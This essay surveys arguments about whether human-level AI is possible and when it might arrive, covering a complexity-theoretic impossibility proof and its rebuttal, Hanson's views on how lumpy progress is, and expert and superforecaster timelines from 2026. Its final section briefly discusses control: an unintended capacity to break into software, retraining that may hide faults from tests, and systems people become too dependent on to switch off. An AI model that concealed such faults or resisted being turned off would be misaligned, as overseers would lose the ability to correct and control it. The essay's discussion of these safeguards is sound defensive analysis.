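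The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each consist of n bits and a yes-or-no label. Either an efficient program of limited size gets every label right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a feasible time once n is large. (This assumes, as nearly all computer scientists do, that a large class of hard problems has no fast solution.) If the engineer had a fast learning method, it would also solve the puzzle:

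1. Give the method the puzzle's examples, as if they were situations and behaviours.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
3. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

Since nothing can solve the puzzle quickly, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists. The work in an "intractable" problem might, for example, double with each extra bit. Thirty bits would then take about a billion steps, and 300 bits, or about 40 letters of text, would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. The researchers infer that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call present systems "decoys". They also rule out building the mind piece by piece, because a fast way to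 make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found the mistake in what amounts to step 1. The engineer's method only has to learn how people behave, but the puzzle's labels may have nothing to do with people. The proof therefore rules out only a method that can learn every pattern of a very broad kind, which computer scientists already knew was impossible. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that the same reasoning would "prove" that no program can learn to sort photographs by their contents, although networks have done this since 2012. It would even rule out a program learning to tell whether a picture is lighter or darker than mid-grey.

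Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, for example, so a learner can ignore most of the patterns an adversary could invent. A learner may also have built-in assumptions that suit its data, as some networks do for images. Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by pointing to people who carry out unlearnable procedures, such as encrypting a message with a secret random key. No learner could predict the result without the key, but human-level AI wouldn't need to, because other people can't either.

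This reply defeats the proof, which has the same limit as Legg's theorem about predictors that must learn everything. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and a future proof might use facts about people to show that it isn't. But such a proof now looks unlikely for a test as easy as Dr. Ingenia's. Although the paper says that existing systems fail even this test, language models pass it easily if the situation is a page of text and the behaviour is the next word a person wrote. They pick the right token from tens of thousands far more often than chance would.

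Children learn to behave like people in a few years from imperfect examples, which shows that a learner with a suitable starting point can do so. But children start with whatever evolution put into the genome, so they don't show that a blank network could do the same. Whether developers can find a suitable starting point is an open question.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith still hold that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, having compared it to a perpetual motion machine in an earlier book. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they dismiss rising test scores because some questions leak into training data, some tests are badly made, and developers tune their models to do well on them. Many tests do have these problems, but the problems can't explain a proof that nobody had written before. Their case survives for open-ended, changing surroundings, where past data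 may be a poor guide to the future. People also cope imperfectly with such surroundings, so Rapaport's reply to the earlier book still applies.

### Whether many small steps give warning

If the search isn't hopeless, forecasters want to know how long it will take and whether anyone will be able to tell when it is nearly over. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Robin Hanson said that the answer depends on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large pieces. He said progress would be lumpier if intelligence were simple, because each discovery would supply a much larger share of an intelligence with ten parts than of one with 100,000.

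Suppose that human-level AI requires some number of equally difficult ideas, which researchers find one after another at random times, and that the average total wait is 200 years. Hanson used a 200-year average as an example, and the rest follows from standard probability:

| Ideas needed | Chance of finishing within 10 years | Within 50 years | Chance of still waiting after 400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
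| 1 | 5% | 22% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 2% | 4% |
| 10 | less than one in a billion | 0.03% | 0.5% |

The average wait is the same in each row, but very early and very late dates are both more likely when fewer ideas are missing, so the possibility that the mind is simple should widen a forecast in both directions. Someone who gives a 30% chance to one missing idea and a 70% chance to ten would put the chance of success within ten years at 1.5%, almost all of it from the case where one idea is missing. Even someone who thinks the mind is probably complicated can't rule out an early date unless they can rule out a simple mind.

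Hanson thought reaching human-level AI would take many small steps. Most research papers receive few citations, and the most cited ones get a fairly small share of all citations. He said this pattern is about the same in every academic field, including mathematics. He expected human-level AI to take at least a century, and he thought experienced researchers knew enough about the remaining work to judge that it wasn't close.

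The record since then supports Hanson's view of how large each advance would be more than his view of how long human-level AI would take. Wiblin follows the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 tests. It rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast once developers began training models to reason in writing. No single model accounts for most of the rise. But progress sped up greatly after one change in training, and Hanson had warned that past rates are a good guide only while the tools, people and incentives stay much the same.

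Steady progress also gave most people little warning. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy called AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, "slop" and thought they needed another decade of work. Two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool. Wiblin, who was also surprised, knows of no breakthrough in those two months on the supposed obstacles, such as learning continuously from experience. His best explanation is that models had gradually become less likely to make a mistake at each step, until handing over a whole task was quicker for programmers than doing it themselves. On this explanation, programmers noticed only the last column of the ten-step example.

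Hanson mentioned another way smooth progress can surprise people. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, years earlier than many had expected. The win was a jump when progress was plotted by date, but it was on trend for the amount of computing power developers had used on Go. A forecaster who knows the trend must still guess how fast companies will increase the computing power they use.

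### Davis's forecast and the obstacles of 2019

Ernest Davis told AI Impacts in 2019 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within 50 years, a forecast that can't be confirmed until 2069. But he also described earlier achievements that would impress him, such as a program that could read a simple story or watch a film and answer questions about it, or one that could answer science questions that are easy for people and hard for computers.

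Language models now routinely answer questions about stories, and some can do it for video. Davis had thought that training networks from examples was unlikely to achieve this without "a major turnaround" towards problems of meaning and common sense, followed by decades of work, but developers kept using that method. He was right that nobody had a good theory of learning, and that is still largely true, but passing the first of his tests did not require one. This is good evidence for step 3 of the accident argument.

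Davis kept his view but gradually raised the standard he set for AI. In *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he wrote that no system could reliably solve problems that combine elementary mathematics with common sense. His frequent co-author Gary Marcus continued the argument in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* (2025), writing that robots will struggle if they can plan only with a full and detailed map of their surroundings. Models have since gone well beyond elementary mathematics, but Marcus's criticism of robots has held up better.

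The obstacles that AI Impacts collected in the same year have fared unevenly:

| Obstacle | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Innate knowledge | Not needed for research mathematics. May explain why children learn from so little |
| Too little data | Text was plentiful enough for many expert skills. Models still use about 100,000 times as much as a child |
| Models of cause and effect | Good enough to find and repair faults in software. Weaker for acting in the physical world |
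| Combining known parts | A small network matched people on an invented language, after training designed for it |
| Abstract rules | Most models in one 2026 study could link new statements step by step |
| Nested structure in language | Largely overcome |
| Transfer between tasks | Strong between related skills, such as programming and security. Models seldom keep what they learn on the job |
| Common sense | Much better in writing, but still uneven |
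| Tasks unsolved for decades | Models answer open-ended questions. Robots still handle objects less well than people do |

Researchers still disagree about how well AI models handle common sense and simple reasoning. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) report that models fail even in some situations that seem easy. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, look for such weaknesses by making natural changes to simple problems. Both papers appeared in January 2026, so neither covers models released later that year. Marcus discusses the survey in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* and still considers reasoning one of the core problems.

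Some reported failures of AI models have been partly due to the test. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examined a claim that models understand very simple statements less well than people, and found that the original comparison had overestimated the people and underestimated the models. Both people and the weaker models had trouble with questions that invited a reasonable but unstated inference.

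Two other arguments on the 2019 list drew on history. One was that researchers had often predicted human-level AI too soon. The other, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, was that some problems take a very long time to solve. Physicists detected gravitational waves 99 years after Einstein predicted them, and chemistry took millennia to develop even though people hoped it would turn lead into gold. Brooks expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years. Nobody can refute that forecast yet, but such comparisons assume that people do all the work, and AI now does some of it.

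### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. This standard is higher than performing about as well as people, though it leaves out physical work.

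The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives approximate overall chances:

| By | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% |
| 2050 | 40% |
| 2065 | 60% |
| 2100 | 80% |

The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. The question is about when experts will *agree*, so these dates could be later than the system's arrival if nobody recognises it at first.

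The spread of dates is wide. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, found that about half the variation in forecasts came from experts disagreeing with each other and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Disagreement about how many ideas are missing would produce this pattern, but the figures don't show that it was the cause.

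Experts in the 2026 survey seem to have been too cautious on a shorter-term forecast. They predicted the best result by the end of the year on a test from METR, which measures AI abilities. The test finds the longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. The median prediction was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

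One such result doesn't show that the forecast date for AGI is also too late. The result concerns software, where a computer can check much of the work. Wiblin describes experiments in which AI managers still struggle to run a real shop or café. METR's figures also come from clearly specified tasks, and the human completion times come from people who were new to the software. Someone who knew it well might finish in a tenth of the time.

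Individual forecasters have repeatedly changed their predicted dates for AGI. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) compares people who have given dates more than once. Most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, and most of those who changed them in 2025 moved them later. Everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. A later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from the forecasters who wrote the scenario AI 2027, moved their dates slightly earlier still. The comparison mixes different definitions of AGI, so the exact shifts mean little. But the swings suggest that a forecast made at any one time deserves a wider range than its author gives it.

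### Preparing for a system that nobody can explain

Hanson concluded from his view of progress that in 2019 it was too early to put much effort into AI's dangers. People would know more later and could use the resources they had saved. He compared early work to asking people in the year 1000 to prevent nuclear war. Engineers can ask what happens if each pipe in a particular power plant design bursts, but they can't do this when they have only the idea of a plant. He thought it would probably be enough to have a hundred people thinking about the problem and a system for tracking progress, so that everyone else would know when to start. He also feared that years of false alarms would lead people to ignore a true one.

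By those standards, it is time to start. Particular systems now exist, and they go wrong in ways that people can study. Tracking is also falling behind. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that the best models had reached the top of METR's scale because METR could not produce hard enough tasks quickly enough.

Other researchers were hopeful because they expected to fix problems as they appeared. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, found this view among several of the five people AI Impacts had interviewed, and noted that it depends on whether developers correct faults properly or just patch them and release the system again. If nobody can explain the system, even careful developers may be unable to tell which they have done. Retraining can stop a bad answer from appearing in any test without removing whatever produced it.

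Developers who build human-level AI by accident can't base a claim of safety on how the system works. They have to rely on external measures, such as testing for abilities they didn't aim for, limiting what the system can access, and releasing it in stages. Anthropic did some of this with Claude Mythos Preview, whose skill at breaking into software was unintended. These tests have to be ready before a training run ends, because developers may not know in advance which run will produce such a system.

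Davis thought it would be fairly easy to build a machine that people can turn off, unless turning it off has become too disruptive, as with a system that controls a power grid. If people fail to recognise human-level AI for some time, they could easily become that dependent on it by giving it more and more work while still regarding it as an ordinary product. So it would help to decide in advance which results would count as human-level, and what a company must be able to run without AI.

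The spread of the forecasts matters more for such plans than the median. By the experts' figures, a government that aims to be ready by 2050 has about a 20% chance of being at least eleven years late. Hanson's point about cost is still a reason to limit what it does early. Detailed rules for machines that nobody has designed would probably be wasted, but better tests, staged release and reliable off switches are also useful for the systems that companies sell today.
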